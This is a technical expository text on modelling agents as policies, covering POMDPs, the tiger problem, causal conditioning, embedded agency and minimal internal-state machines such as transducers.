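# Modelling an agent as a policy: from observation streams to actions, and the partially observable Markov decision process

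## The parts of the model: agent, environment, observations and actions

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is anything that receives signals from its surroundings, called its environment, and sends signals back. A model of an agent specifies which signals can pass in each direction and how the outgoing signals depend on those already received. An agent need not be intelligent. *Agents and Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook (2023), lists a person, a dog, a worm, a lamp and a corporation among its examples.

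A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a common way to describe the agent's environment. In a POMDP the environment is always in one of several states, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent's actions change the state, with partly random results, and bring rewards or penalties. Each observation gives the agent imperfect information about the state.

### The loop

The model divides time into steps, which need not be equally long. Poole and Mackworth allow a step every hundredth of a second, every day, or whenever something interesting happens. At each step the agent receives one signal, its observation, and emits one signal, its action. The action may change the environment, which produces the next observation, so the agent can influence what it observes later.

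Poole and Mackworth's running example is a program that buys toilet paper for a household. Each day it observes the price and the number of rolls in stock, and its action is the number of rolls to order, which may be zero. A large order on Monday changes the stock it observes later in the week, but presumably not the price. An order for twelve rolls may not be filled, since the shop may have sold out or the price may have changed. The model therefore counts only the order as the action and treats what happens to the order as part of the environment. Poole and Mackworth call the observation a "percept" and the action a "command"; researchers in reinforcement learning mostly say "observation" and "action".

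A conversation can be modelled the same way. In an example from *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023), the agent is a language model, the observations are the messages a user may send it, and the actions are the messages it may send back. What the user writes next will usually depend on the last reply, so the agent's actions affect its later observations.

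The history is the sequence of all observations and actions so far. When the shopping program chooses its order on the tenth day, its history contains ten prices, ten stock readings and nine orders. The order cannot depend on the eleventh day's price, because that price is not yet in the history.

Authors differ on whether the agent observes or acts first. The shopping program reads a price before it places an order, whereas in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) the agent acts first and must choose that action with an empty history. Authors also differ on whether the environment changes state before or after it produces an observation. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, puts the change of state first, notes that other authors reverse the order, and regards the two versions as equivalent apart from slight changes to the formulas.

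### Conditional probability and the Markov property

Most environments answer the same action differently on different occasions, so the model needs probabilities, and nearly all of them are conditional. The conditional probability of $x$ given $y$, written $P(x \mid y)$, is the chance of $x$ among the cases in which $y$ holds:

$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{P(x \text{ and } y)}{P(y)}.$$

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of the probability that a self-driving car will observe Bud's Diner on the right if it drives down the street, given a particular history of earlier turns. If cars with that history drove down the street a hundred times and saw the diner ninety times, the probability would be about 0.9. After a different history, the car may be on a different street, and the probability may be close to zero.

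*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes the entire environment as a function that gives the probability of each possible next observation for every history and action. The process that produces the observations may be arbitrarily complicated, but the agent interacts with it only through actions and observations. A designer therefore loses nothing by treating the environment as a device that draws the next observation from those probabilities.

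The description quickly becomes too large. With only two possible actions and two possible observations, each step can go four ways, so after ten steps there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, different histories. A useful model needs some way to discard most of the past.

The Markov property gives one. Suppose that at each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$ and the agent emits the action $a_t$. The states have the Markov property if the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, so that the earlier past adds nothing:

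$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, s_0, a_0) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Monahan illustrates the Markov property with an old example from Howard, in which a frog jumps from lily pad to lily pad. Where the frog lands depends on the pad it leaves and on the jump, but not on how it reached that pad. In lecture slides, Wu (2023) gives the Atari game Breakout, in which a ball bounces off a paddle and a wall of bricks, as a case where the property can fail. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so if the frame is treated as the state, earlier frames help to predict the next one.

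Monahan then adds fog to the pond. The frog still moves by the same law, but it no longer knows which pad it is on and can only gather clues before it jumps. The frog's pad is now a hidden state, a state of the environment that the agent does not observe directly.

### Where the two halves come from

The account of the agent comes from artificial intelligence. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a mid-1990s paper by Russell and Subramanian, defines an agent as any physical thing that one chooses to describe by what it perceives and does, whether or not it thinks. The paper's "agent function" takes the sequence of percepts so far and returns an action, which may be a null action while the agent is still computing. Russell and Subramanian distinguish this function from the program that implements it, so two quite different programs can implement the same function. They call this treatment fairly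 standard.

Poole and Mackworth express the same idea in terms of whole streams. A percept trace records the percept received at each time point in the agent's life, and a command trace does the same for commands. A transduction is a function from percept traces to command traces in which the command at any time depends only on percepts up to and including that time. Their transduction for the shopping program is to order four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen are in stock and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days; order one dozen if fewer than a dozen are in stock; and otherwise order nothing. This rule specifies what the program does in every situation it can meet, without including a goal or any beliefs about the toilet-paper market. In an earlier edition of the textbook, under the heading *The Agent Function*, Poole and Mackworth suggest that one can see such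 a function as "the most general specification of an agent". More recent work lets the function return probabilities over actions and often calls it a policy; *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) denies any real distinction between an agent and a policy.

The account of the environment is older and comes from control theory and operations research. According to Monahan's history, Shiryaev and Dynkin were the first to study how to control a random process with incomplete information about its state, and Drake built the first explicit POMDP. Åström followed with *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), and Monahan credits him and Aoki with formulating the problem for a finite number of steps. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) gave a method for calculating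 the best policy for this finite problem. Its example is machine maintenance, where whoever decides on a repair may have to judge the machine's internal condition from what it produces.

Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, brought the POMDP into AI, where planning researchers had mostly assumed that actions have certain results. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) give a fuller account in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, which begins with a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn or fails to move when it means to, and it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It could be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of a floor but not know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh, so it may do well to look for a landmark. A POMDP has no separate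 category for actions that gather information, because almost any action both changes the world and provides information. For example, stopping to ask the way also takes time, and driving into a wall also reveals a dead end.

Russell and Subramanian's model of the environment converts easily to a POMDP. It has a set of states, a rule for how actions change them, and a "perceptual filter" that determines what the agent receives in each state. Their environment is deterministic, which they say is only for ease of exposition. A POMDP replaces the transition rule and the filter with probabilities, and assigns a reward to each combination of state and action. Monahan points out that the decision maker in a POMDP knows all the probabilities and rewards, and lacks only the current state. This is a strong assumption, since a robot without a map of the building would not know all the probabilities.

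### The tiger problem

The standard small example is the tiger problem, which Cassandra and colleagues introduced as a modified version of a classic puzzle and to which Kaelbling and colleagues later gave exact rewards. An agent stands before two closed doors. A tiger is behind one of them, left or right with equal chance, and a prize is behind the other. At each step the agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door, and it then hears a growl from the left or from the right. The tiger's position is the hidden state. These are the full rules:

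| Action | Reward if the tiger is left | Reward if the tiger is right | Tiger's position afterwards | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | −1 | Unchanged | Growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85, from the other side with probability 0.15 |
| Open left door | −100 | +10 | Left or right, 0.5 each | Growl from left or right, 0.5 each |
| Open right door | +10 | −100 | Left or right, 0.5 each | Growl from left or right, 0.5 each |

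The agent acts before it has heard anything, so its first action is based on an empty history. The problem continues after the agent opens a door. The tiger is again placed at random behind one of the two doors, and the next growl is equally likely to be heard from either door, wherever the tiger is. The prize or injury shows where the tiger was, but the tiger may have moved since, so this doesn't help the agent choose its next door.

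Opening a door without listening earns 10 half the time and loses 100 half the time, an average of −45, while listening always yields −1. Suppose the agent listens twice, hears the growl on the left both times, and then opens the right-hand door. Its total reward is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 if the growls were accurate and −1 − 1 − 100 = −102 if both were misleading.

The example also shows how a hidden state can have the Markov property while the observations lack it. Let the agent do nothing but listen. The tiger stays where it is, so its present position settles its next one. Now suppose that the latest growl came from the left, and consider the chance that the next one will too. If the growl before the latest also came from the left, the chance is

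$$\frac{\tfrac12(0.85^3 + 0.15^3)}{\tfrac12(0.85^2 + 0.15^2)} = \frac{0.30875}{0.3725} \approx 0.83.$$

If the growl before the latest came from the right, the two cancel out and the chance is exactly 0.5. The forecast differs between the two cases even though the latest observation is the same, so an agent that remembered only the last growl would lose information it could use.

### What the model is for

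Some people want such a model to build an agent. Kaelbling and colleagues, for example, start from a complete and correct description of the world and its rewards and look for an optimal way to behave. For the tiger problem, the solution is a rule for when to stop listening and which door to open.

Others want to predict an agent that already exists. As Russell and Subramanian recount, economists have long forecast markets by treating the participants as perfectly rational, and Herbert Simon objected that real participants have limited time and ability to deliberate. His objection applies to any forecast that assumes optimal behaviour, but not to a model that only records how actions depend on histories, because such a model needs no rewards and can fit a foolish agent as well as a clever one.

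The definitions so far don't settle whether something is an agent in a richer sense, with beliefs and goals. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* notes that agent and environment are formally symmetric, because swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. By that standard, the doors and the tiger together are an agent that receives "listen" as an observation and emits growls as actions. Few people would say this agent has a goal, but they would need a reason beyond the exchange of signals.

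Modelling an agent has a natural order. The modeller first draws the boundary between agent and environment, which fixes what counts as an observation and what counts as an action. The second step is to specify the policy, the rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every history. Because histories grow without limit and the agent's memory is finite, the third step is to find the internal state, the part of the past that the agent has to carry from one time step to the next. These three steps require no theory of what lies outside the boundary. The fourth step is to model the environment, with its hidden states and probabilities, and the fifth is to define value, the expected sum of future rewards, by which policies are compared. A designer can stop there, but someone who has found a machine and wants to know whether its internal states amount to beliefs, and its behaviour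 to the pursuit of a goal, must also interpret the model.

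## Drawing the boundary and writing the policy as a map

A modeller draws the boundary between an agent and its environment by listing the signals the agent can receive and those it can send. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* defines these as a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$ with at least one member and a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ with at least two, so the agent always has a choice.

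Drawing the boundary differently can change the policy even when the physical system stays the same. Suppose the tiger always growls from its own side, and the 15% of misleading growls come from a fault in the agent's ear. If the modeller counts the ear as part of the environment, the observation is the signal that leaves the ear, and an agent that listens once and then opens the door opposite the growl has a deterministic policy. If the modeller counts the ear as part of the agent, the observation is the true sound at the door, and the same agent opens the safe door with probability 0.85 and the tiger's door with probability 0.15. Moving the boundary shifts the randomness from the environment into the policy without changing how often the agent is predicted to be mauled.

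### The two maps

Once the lists are settled, a history of $t$ steps is a sequence $h_t = a_0 o_1 a_1 o_2 \dots a_{t-1} o_t$, and $h_0$ is the empty history. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of all histories and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ for the set of all probability distributions over the actions. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $e$ are then two functions:

$$\pi : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}), \qquad e : \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O}).$$

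The policy gives the probability of each action given the history, and the environment gives the probability of each observation given the history and the action just taken. Because observations can depend on the whole history, these definitions cover POMDPs and also environments in which no short summary of the past is enough to predict the next observation.

The policy returns probabilities because some agents choose actions at random, and because other agents' actions depend on something the modeller has not recorded, such as a faulty ear. A deterministic policy, like Poole and Mackworth's rule for buying toilet paper, is the special case in which, after each history, one action has probability 1.

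The history includes the agent's own past actions. A deterministic policy doesn't need them, because its first action is always the same and each later action can be worked out from the observations so far, but a random policy may. For example, an agent might open a door at random and open the other one on the next step. The growl between the two steps is equally likely to come from either side, whichever door the agent opened first, so no function of the growls alone could reproduce the alternation.

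The history contains nothing from the future. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, state this requirement for any channel whose outputs do not affect its later inputs:

$$P(\text{past outputs} \mid \text{past inputs, future inputs}) = P(\text{past outputs} \mid \text{past inputs}).$$

They prove that a family of conditional probabilities meets the requirement exactly when some transducer, a machine with internal state, could produce it. The requirement therefore excludes only behaviour that no machine could carry out in time order. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, compare violating the requirement to writing down tomorrow's lottery numbers today.

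### How many policies there are

Over four steps of the tiger problem, a deterministic policy specifies 15 actions, one for each sequence of growls the agent could have heard so far. There is one such sequence before the first action (the empty one), two before the second, four before the third and eight before the fourth, and $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$. With three actions available each time, there are $3^{15}$, or 14,348,907, deterministic policies. One is to listen every time, and another is to open the left-hand door every time. With five steps, a policy specifies 31 actions and there are about $6 \times 10^{14}$ policies, and with ten steps the number of policies has 489 digits.

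This count treats two rules as the same policy if they differ only after histories that neither would ever produce. As a function, however, $\pi$ must be defined on those histories too. Each step has six possibilities (three actions times two growls), so there are $1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259$ histories of at most three steps, and $3^{259}$ deterministic functions on them, or about $4 \times 10^{123}$. Most of the differences between these functions never affect what the agent does, since an agent that always begins by listening never meets a history that begins with an open door. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "realizable" for the histories that a particular agent and environment can produce together with non-zero probability.

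Random policies form a continuum. After each history, a random policy has three probabilities that must sum to 1, which leaves two free numbers. Describing a random policy over four steps therefore takes 518 numbers.

The size of the problem also depends on where the modeller draws the boundary, including whether the agent observes its rewards. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* leaves this open. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses "percept" for an observation and a reward together. If the agent in the tiger problem observes its rewards, opening a door can have four visible results instead of two, and the number of deterministic policies over four steps rises from 14 million to about $1.7 \times 10^{37}$. None of the additional policies beats the best of the original ones, because the reward shows only where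 the tiger used to be.

### Separating the agent's part from the environment's

When an agent and an environment interact, they produce a history with some probability. The chain rule splits the probability of any sequence into the probability of its first item, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. For two steps,

$$P(a_0 o_1 a_1 o_2) = P(a_0)\, P(o_1 \mid a_0)\, P(a_1 \mid a_0 o_1)\, P(o_2 \mid a_0 o_1 a_1).$$

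The first and third factors come from the policy, and the second and fourth come from the environment. Sorting the factors gives, for a history of any length,

$$P(h_t) = \underbrace{\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)}_{\pi(a \,\|\, o)} \; \underbrace{\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} e(o_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k)}_{e(o \,\|\, a)}.$$

The double bar stands for causal conditioning, in which each factor depends only on earlier signals. Ehrlich and colleagues credit the chain rule for causal conditioning to a 1990 paper by Massey.

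Suppose an agent listens first. If it hears a growl from the left, it listens again with probability 0.8, and after two growls from the left it opens the right-hand door. Take the history in which it listens, hears left, listens, hears left, opens the right-hand door and hears left once more. The probabilities of the agent's actions multiply to $1 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. The environment's probabilities are 0.5 for the first growl, $0.3725/0.5 = 0.745$ for a second growl from the same side, and 0.5 for the uninformative growl after the door opens, which multiply to about 0.186. Multiplying the two products gives the whole history a probability of 0.149. The 0.8 depends only on the agent's policy, including how cautious it is, and the 0.186 only on the environment, including how thick the doors are.

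For any one sequence of observations, the agent's product sums to 1 over all possible sequences of actions. The last action appears only in the last factor, and the policy's probabilities sum to 1, so summing over that action removes the factor. The same step then removes each earlier factor in turn. The agent's product is therefore a probability distribution over action sequences. It gives the probability that the agent would produce each sequence if the observations were fixed in advance and did not depend on its actions.

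The ordinary conditional probability of the actions given the whole stream of observations, which a researcher might instead compute from many recorded runs, gives the wrong map whenever the actions influence the observations. Ehrlich and colleagues show this with two simple agents. One emits 0 or 1 with equal chance at every step, and the other copies each signal and sends it back. The first agent ignores its observations, and its true policy gives every sequence of $n$ actions the same probability, $1/2^n$. But given the whole stream of returned signals, its actions are certain, because each returned signal repeats the action before it. Treating this conditional probability as the policy would therefore imply that the agent foresees every observation and matches it.

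The size of the error follows from dividing the joint probability by the probability of the observations:

$$P(a \mid o) = \pi(a \,\|\, o) \times \frac{e(o \,\|\, a)}{P(o)}.$$

The fraction is always 1 only if the observations have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, that is, if there is no feedback.

The error also appears in the tiger problem. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at its first step to decide whether to listen or open the left-hand door, then listens at the next two steps. If all three growls come from the left, the probability that it began by listening is 0.624. If the first comes from the left and the other two from the right, it is 0.255. An investigator can properly use later growls to work out what the agent did. But the agent's policy at the first step gives listening a probability of 0.5 in both cases, because the agent had heard nothing when it chose.

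*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three objects: the agent channel, which gives actions in response to observations; the environment channel, which gives observations in response to actions; and the joint process that results when the two interact. The joint process may reveal only part of either channel. In one example, the environment contains a hidden bit, which one action resets at random and the other leaves unchanged. The agent never leaves the bit unchanged more than twice in a row, so even an endless record of the interaction can't, on its own, show how the environment would respond if the agent did so three times in a row.

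### Any two streams can be split into agent and environment

Conversely, Ehrlich and colleagues prove that for any joint process of two streams, $x$ and $y$, there are two transducers that produce exactly that process when each takes the other's output as its input. They call this result Feedback Universality.

The proof begins with the joint probability of the two streams and splits it by time step, so that each factor is the probability of the pair $(x_t, y_t)$ given everything earlier. Each of these factors then splits again:

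$$P(x_t, y_t \mid \text{past}) = P(y_t \mid \text{past}) \; P(x_t \mid y_t, \text{past}).$$

Collecting the factors for $y$ gives a channel from $x$ to $y$, and collecting those for $x$ gives a channel from $y$ to $x$. By the same summing argument as before, neither channel's outputs depend on later inputs. A transducer can therefore produce each channel, and the two transducers together reproduce the original streams.

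The theorem places no condition on what the streams are. They could be the daily temperature and rainfall of a town. One transducer would then emit temperatures in response to rainfall, and the other would emit rainfall in response to temperatures. This description is legitimate, but it gives no reason to think the town's temperature is an agent in any interesting sense.

The split isn't unique either. Ehrlich and colleagues put $y$ before $x$ within each step, and note that the opposite order would work equally well. Suppose the two streams are coin tosses that always agree. If $y$ comes first, the machine for $y$ tosses the coin and the machine for $x$ copies the result. If $x$ comes first, the machines swap roles. The record is the same in both cases. An experimenter could cut the connection and feed one machine chosen signals to see whether it copies them, but a record of undisturbed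 interaction doesn't include such a test.

Data alone therefore do not show where an agent ends. In a network without feedback, we can rule out ways of dividing the system that would require using future inputs. With feedback, Ehrlich and colleagues find no comparable yes-or-no test. They see little difficulty in treating each person in a country as an agent, and ask whether every cell in a body could be treated the same way. They answer that some such description always exists, and that its usefulness is a matter of degree.

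One way they measure usefulness is to count the numbers an observer must keep up to date to predict the streams. For example, suppose two machines have three internal states each, and the first sends the second one of three signals. An observer who treats the pair as a single system may need 26 numbers, while an observer who follows the machines separately needs at most 10. This gives a reason to prefer some boundaries to others. But a process may allow several splits that need few numbers, and Ehrlich and colleagues say that their framework raises, but does not settle, the question of where one agent ends and another begins.

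### Agents inside the world they act on

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises the more basic difficulty that a real agent may have no clean boundary. It contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence, as every physical agent does. Alexei learns about the game only from the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. The paper lists four ways in which Emmy's position differs from his: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her.

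Demski and Garrabrant's example of a theory that fits Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from rewards. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so AIXI could not be part of any environment it considers. They call such agents "dualistic".

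The channels become unclear when the world contains copies of the agent. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, they will do the same thing. A modeller could draw a single boundary around both robots, or a separate boundary around each, which makes the second robot's action part of the first one's environment. With separate boundaries, the environment's map has to specify how the second robot behaves when the first takes an action other than the one their program selects, although the two never act differently.

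Self-knowledge causes another kind of trouble, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. Suppose it knows its own program so well that it is certain it will take the ten. Taking the five then has probability zero, and the conditional probability of any result given that action is $0/0$, which is undefined, so the agent can't compare the two actions by conditioning on each.

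An agent that reasons by logical proof can do even worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that looks for a proof of a statement of the form "taking the five gives me $x$, and taking the ten gives me $y$". If it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. One such statement is that the five gives 5 and the ten gives 0. If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the five. The part about the ten would then be true by default, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, we can prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

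These objections matter most when an agent has to reason about itself, and less when an outside observer only wants to record how Emmy's actions depend on her observations. The observer may be larger than Emmy, and can ask what she would do after a given history without having to make her choice. But the observer still needs channels and has to assume that the world affects Emmy only through them.

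### Agents that change

That assumption is part of what Wyeth and Hutter mean by a fixed policy. In AIXI, nothing that happens in the environment overwrites the policy, although the actions adapt to what the agent perceives. But real systems change. People form habits and forget things, engineers retrain and repair programs, and machines wear out. Someone who thinks of their own way of deciding as fixed may put off a task, believing they could do it equally well tomorrow, and overlook that putting it off can become a habit.

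The theory already covers some of this change because the policy takes the whole history as its input. For example, an agent might open a door after a single growl during its first hundred steps, and from then on wait for two growls from the same side. A single policy describes both periods, since every history shows how many steps have passed. A single policy also describes a program that learns from its observations. The complete rule stays fixed, including the part that describes how experience changes behaviour.

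*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* makes this reply precise. It defines a learning rule as a function that selects one agent from a set of simpler agents after each history. The selected agent's policy then determines the next action. For a neural network, the simpler agents could be copies of the network, one for each possible setting of its weights, and the learning rule could be the training procedure that selects the next setting. The paper proves that every agent, in every environment, has infinitely many descriptions of this kind that use a set not containing the agent itself.

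The proof shows that a policy can express learning, but the paper's definition is so general that even an agent that always listens can count as learning. That agent can be described as switching at every step between two simpler agents, one of which listens on even-numbered steps and opens the left-hand door on odd-numbered ones, while the other does the reverse. Because it never settles on either of them, it is a "continual learning agent" relative to that pair. The paper accepts that the label depends on the chosen set of simpler agents. The form of an agent's policy doesn't show whether the agent learns in the ordinary sense.

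Changes that bypass the observations are harder to model. Suppose an engineer sometimes replaces a robot's program overnight and leaves no trace in what the robot observes. The robot may then act in either of two ways after the same history. The modeller could move the boundary by adding the engineer's intervention to the observations, or could treat it as chance. Treating it as chance works only while the engineer keeps behaving the same way. If she replaces the program whenever the robot has damaged something, a policy fitted to the record mixes the robot's responses with hers, and it will probably fail in a building with a different engineer.

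Damage that ends the interaction is easier to include. Wyeth and Hutter use probabilities that may sum to less than 1, and the shortfall represents the chance that the sequence stops.

### Agents that predict themselves

A more ambitious reply puts the agent inside its own model of the world. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to do this, a version of AIXI they call joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and percepts together as one stream governed by the same rules. They apply its prediction method to an environment that copies each action back as the next percept. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the method never learns this rule, and the probability it assigns to the correct sequence of percepts shrinks towards zero.

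The result covers only sequences of actions chosen to defeat the predictor, which Joint AIXI might never take. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether Joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments. They also show that, after a standard rescaling of the probabilities, the method learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even when an adversary picks the actions.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a general theory. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about which environment it faces and treats its policy as separate from that environment. An embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about which universe it is in, where a universe produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent predicts its next action just as it predicts its next percept and updates its beliefs on both, so its own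 behaviour can be evidence about the rest of the world.

This matters most when other agents resemble the agent. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the same AI must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An ordinary agent treats its twin's choice as independent of its own and defects. An embedded agent can take its own cooperation as evidence that its twin will cooperate too, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues defend this as rational, while acknowledging that causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, ignores such evidence and considers only an action's effects.

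The theory's guarantees depend on a condition called the grain of truth, which requires the agent's initial beliefs to give some weight to the universe it is actually in. Its predictions then converge on the true probabilities, even if that universe keeps changing. The condition is difficult to meet when several such agents interact. Suppose the first agent's list of possibilities lacks the second agent's policy, so a theorist adds it. This changes the first agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the second agent's list. Adding that policy changes the second agent's best policy in turn, and the additions may never end. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing a class of possible universes that includes agents that reason with that same class.

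An embedded Bayesian agent includes itself in its model of the world. If its initial beliefs cover every computable universe, every finite sequence of actions has nonzero probability, so the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem disappears. But if the agent is almost certain that it won't take an action, its estimate of the result depends on the unlikely universes where it does, and may be poor.

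The objection about size remains, because no agent that fits inside a computable world could calculate over all computable universes. Wyeth and Hutter make a similar point about reflective AIXI, an earlier variant that avoids the gap between agent and environment by giving both access to the same idealised oracle. Reflective AIXI still requires unlimited computation, and they say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own self-improvement.

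The objection about channels also still applies, because embedded Bayesian agents choose actions and receive percepts from sets that the theorist has specified in advance. The most extreme model proposed by Orseau and Ring drops these predefined sets and treats the agent as only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter write that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

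## Finding the internal state the policy needs

Since histories grow without limit, a real agent has to carry something smaller from one step to the next. Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, describes such an agent with two functions on a set $\mathcal{M}$ of internal states:

$$\pi : \mathcal{M} \to \mathcal{A}, \qquad U : \mathcal{M} \times \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{O} \to \mathcal{M}.$$

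The function $\pi$ uses the current internal state to select an action. The function $U$ takes that state, the action and the observation that follows, and returns the next internal state.

Every deterministic policy fits this form, because the internal state can be the whole history, with $U$ appending the latest action and observation. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri prove the corresponding fact about environments in *AI in a vat* (2025). An agent that can't store the whole history has to discard part of it, and it can safely discard whatever makes no difference to its later actions.

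### Sorting histories into classes

If an agent would respond the same way after either of two histories, whatever it observed from then on, it doesn't need to remember which one occurred. We find the internal states by grouping all histories that are equivalent in this sense and treating each group as one state.

Formally, $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same class if, for every length $n$, every future observation sequence $o'_1 \dots o'_n$ and every action sequence $a'_0 \dots a'_n$,

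$$\prod_{k=0}^{n} \pi(a'_k \mid h\, a'_0 o'_1 \dots a'_{k-1} o'_k) = \prod_{k=0}^{n} \pi(a'_k \mid h'\, a'_0 o'_1 \dots a'_{k-1} o'_k).$$

Each side is the probability that the agent would produce those actions if someone fed it those observations. The modeller needs to compare only histories that the agent can produce.

In a simple policy for the tiger problem, the agent listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer growls. After opening a door, it ignores the next growl, which is uninformative, and restarts its count. The lead is the number of left growls minus the number of right growls in the current count.

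After the growls left, right, left, the lead is +1, just as it is after a single left growl. The agent's later actions depend on the lead and on nothing else in the history, so these two histories belong together. Once the agent has opened a door and heard the next growl, it is back where it started, and its history joins the class of the empty history. The 1,024 possible sequences of ten growls all end in one of five classes:

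| State (lead) | Action | Next state after a left growl | Next state after a right growl |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Open left door | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | Listen | 0 | −2 |
| 0 (start) | Listen | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | Listen | +2 | 0 |
| +2 | Open right door | 0 | 0 |

The definition covers every possible future, but because the table is finite, we can quickly check whether any two rows could be merged. We first group the states by their actions, which puts −2 and +2 in groups of their own and leaves −1, 0 and +1 together. We then split any group whose members move to different groups after the same growl, and repeat until nothing changes. A left growl moves +1 to the state in which the agent opens the right-hand door, while from −1 and 0 the agent goes on listening. A right growl moves −1 to the state in which the agent opens the left-hand door, while from 0 it goes on listening. All five states are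 therefore different, and no rows can be merged.

No fixed window of recent events, however long, could replace these states. Suppose the window covers the last hundred steps, in which the agent only listened and the growls alternated between left and right, ending on the right. The lead may have been swinging between 0 and +1, in which case it is now 0, or between −1 and 0, in which case it is now −1. If another right growl comes, the agent will listen in the first case and open the left-hand door in the second. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) describes a similar machine that reads zeros and ones. It copies its input if the number of ones since the last zero is even, and emits the result of a coin toss if that number is odd. The machine only has to keep track of whether the count is odd or even, but no fixed window of past inputs and outputs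 is always long enough to determine this.

### Moore machines, Mealy machines and transducers

The tiger controller is a Moore machine, so its output depends only on its current internal state. In a Mealy machine, the output also depends on the input that has just arrived. A Mealy machine for the same tiger policy would emit each action in response to a growl. It would need a separately specified first action, because no growl comes before it.

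The Mealy version needs only four states. It can use the same state after the agent opens either door, because in both cases the agent ignores the next growl, listens and counts from zero. The Moore machine needs separate states for −2 and +2 because its state alone determines which door to open. The number of states therefore depends slightly on whether the modeller records the state just before or just after an action.

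Both kinds of machine are special cases of a transducer, which may also choose its outputs and its next state at random. For an agent, a transducer consists of a set of internal states, a probability $p(m_0)$ of starting in each of them, and a rule

$$T(a, m' \mid m, o),$$

which gives the probability that a machine in state $m$ emits $a$ and moves to $m'$ when the observation is $o$. To find the probability of a whole sequence of actions, we follow every path the machine could take through its states, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results. In the form that Ehrlich and colleagues use, with each action paired with the observation that follows it, the formula is

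$$\pi(a_0 \dots a_{n-1} \,\|\, o_1 \dots o_n) = \sum_{m_0, \dots, m_n} p(m_0) \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} T(a_k, m_{k+1} \mid m_k, o_{k+1}).$$

The double bar again stands for causal conditioning. Since $a_k$ comes before $o_{k+1}$ in the tiger problem, $T$ must also satisfy the condition that the action's probability can depend on $m$ but not on $o$. Rosas and colleagues call such a machine "input-Moore" and treat the condition as a matter of how one numbers the time steps.

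The agent with a faulty ear shows why the formula needs a sum. Here the ear, which reports the wrong side 15% of the time, counts as part of the agent, and the agent applies the two-growl rule to the ear's reports. If the tiger growls twice from the left, the agent listens a third time only if the ear got one growl right and the other wrong. The lead then goes from 0 to +1 and back, with probability $0.85 \times 0.15$, or from 0 to −1 and back, with probability $0.15 \times 0.85$. Both paths produce the same three actions, so their probabilities are added, and the probability of listening three times is $0.1275 + 0.1275 = 0.255$.

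### Why this machine is minimal and predictive

Barnett and Crutchfield apply the sorting procedure to channels in general. They put two pasts, each consisting of inputs and outputs, in the same class if both lead to the same probabilities of future outputs for every future input. They call these classes causal states, and the machine made from the states and the probabilities of moving between them the epsilon-transducer.

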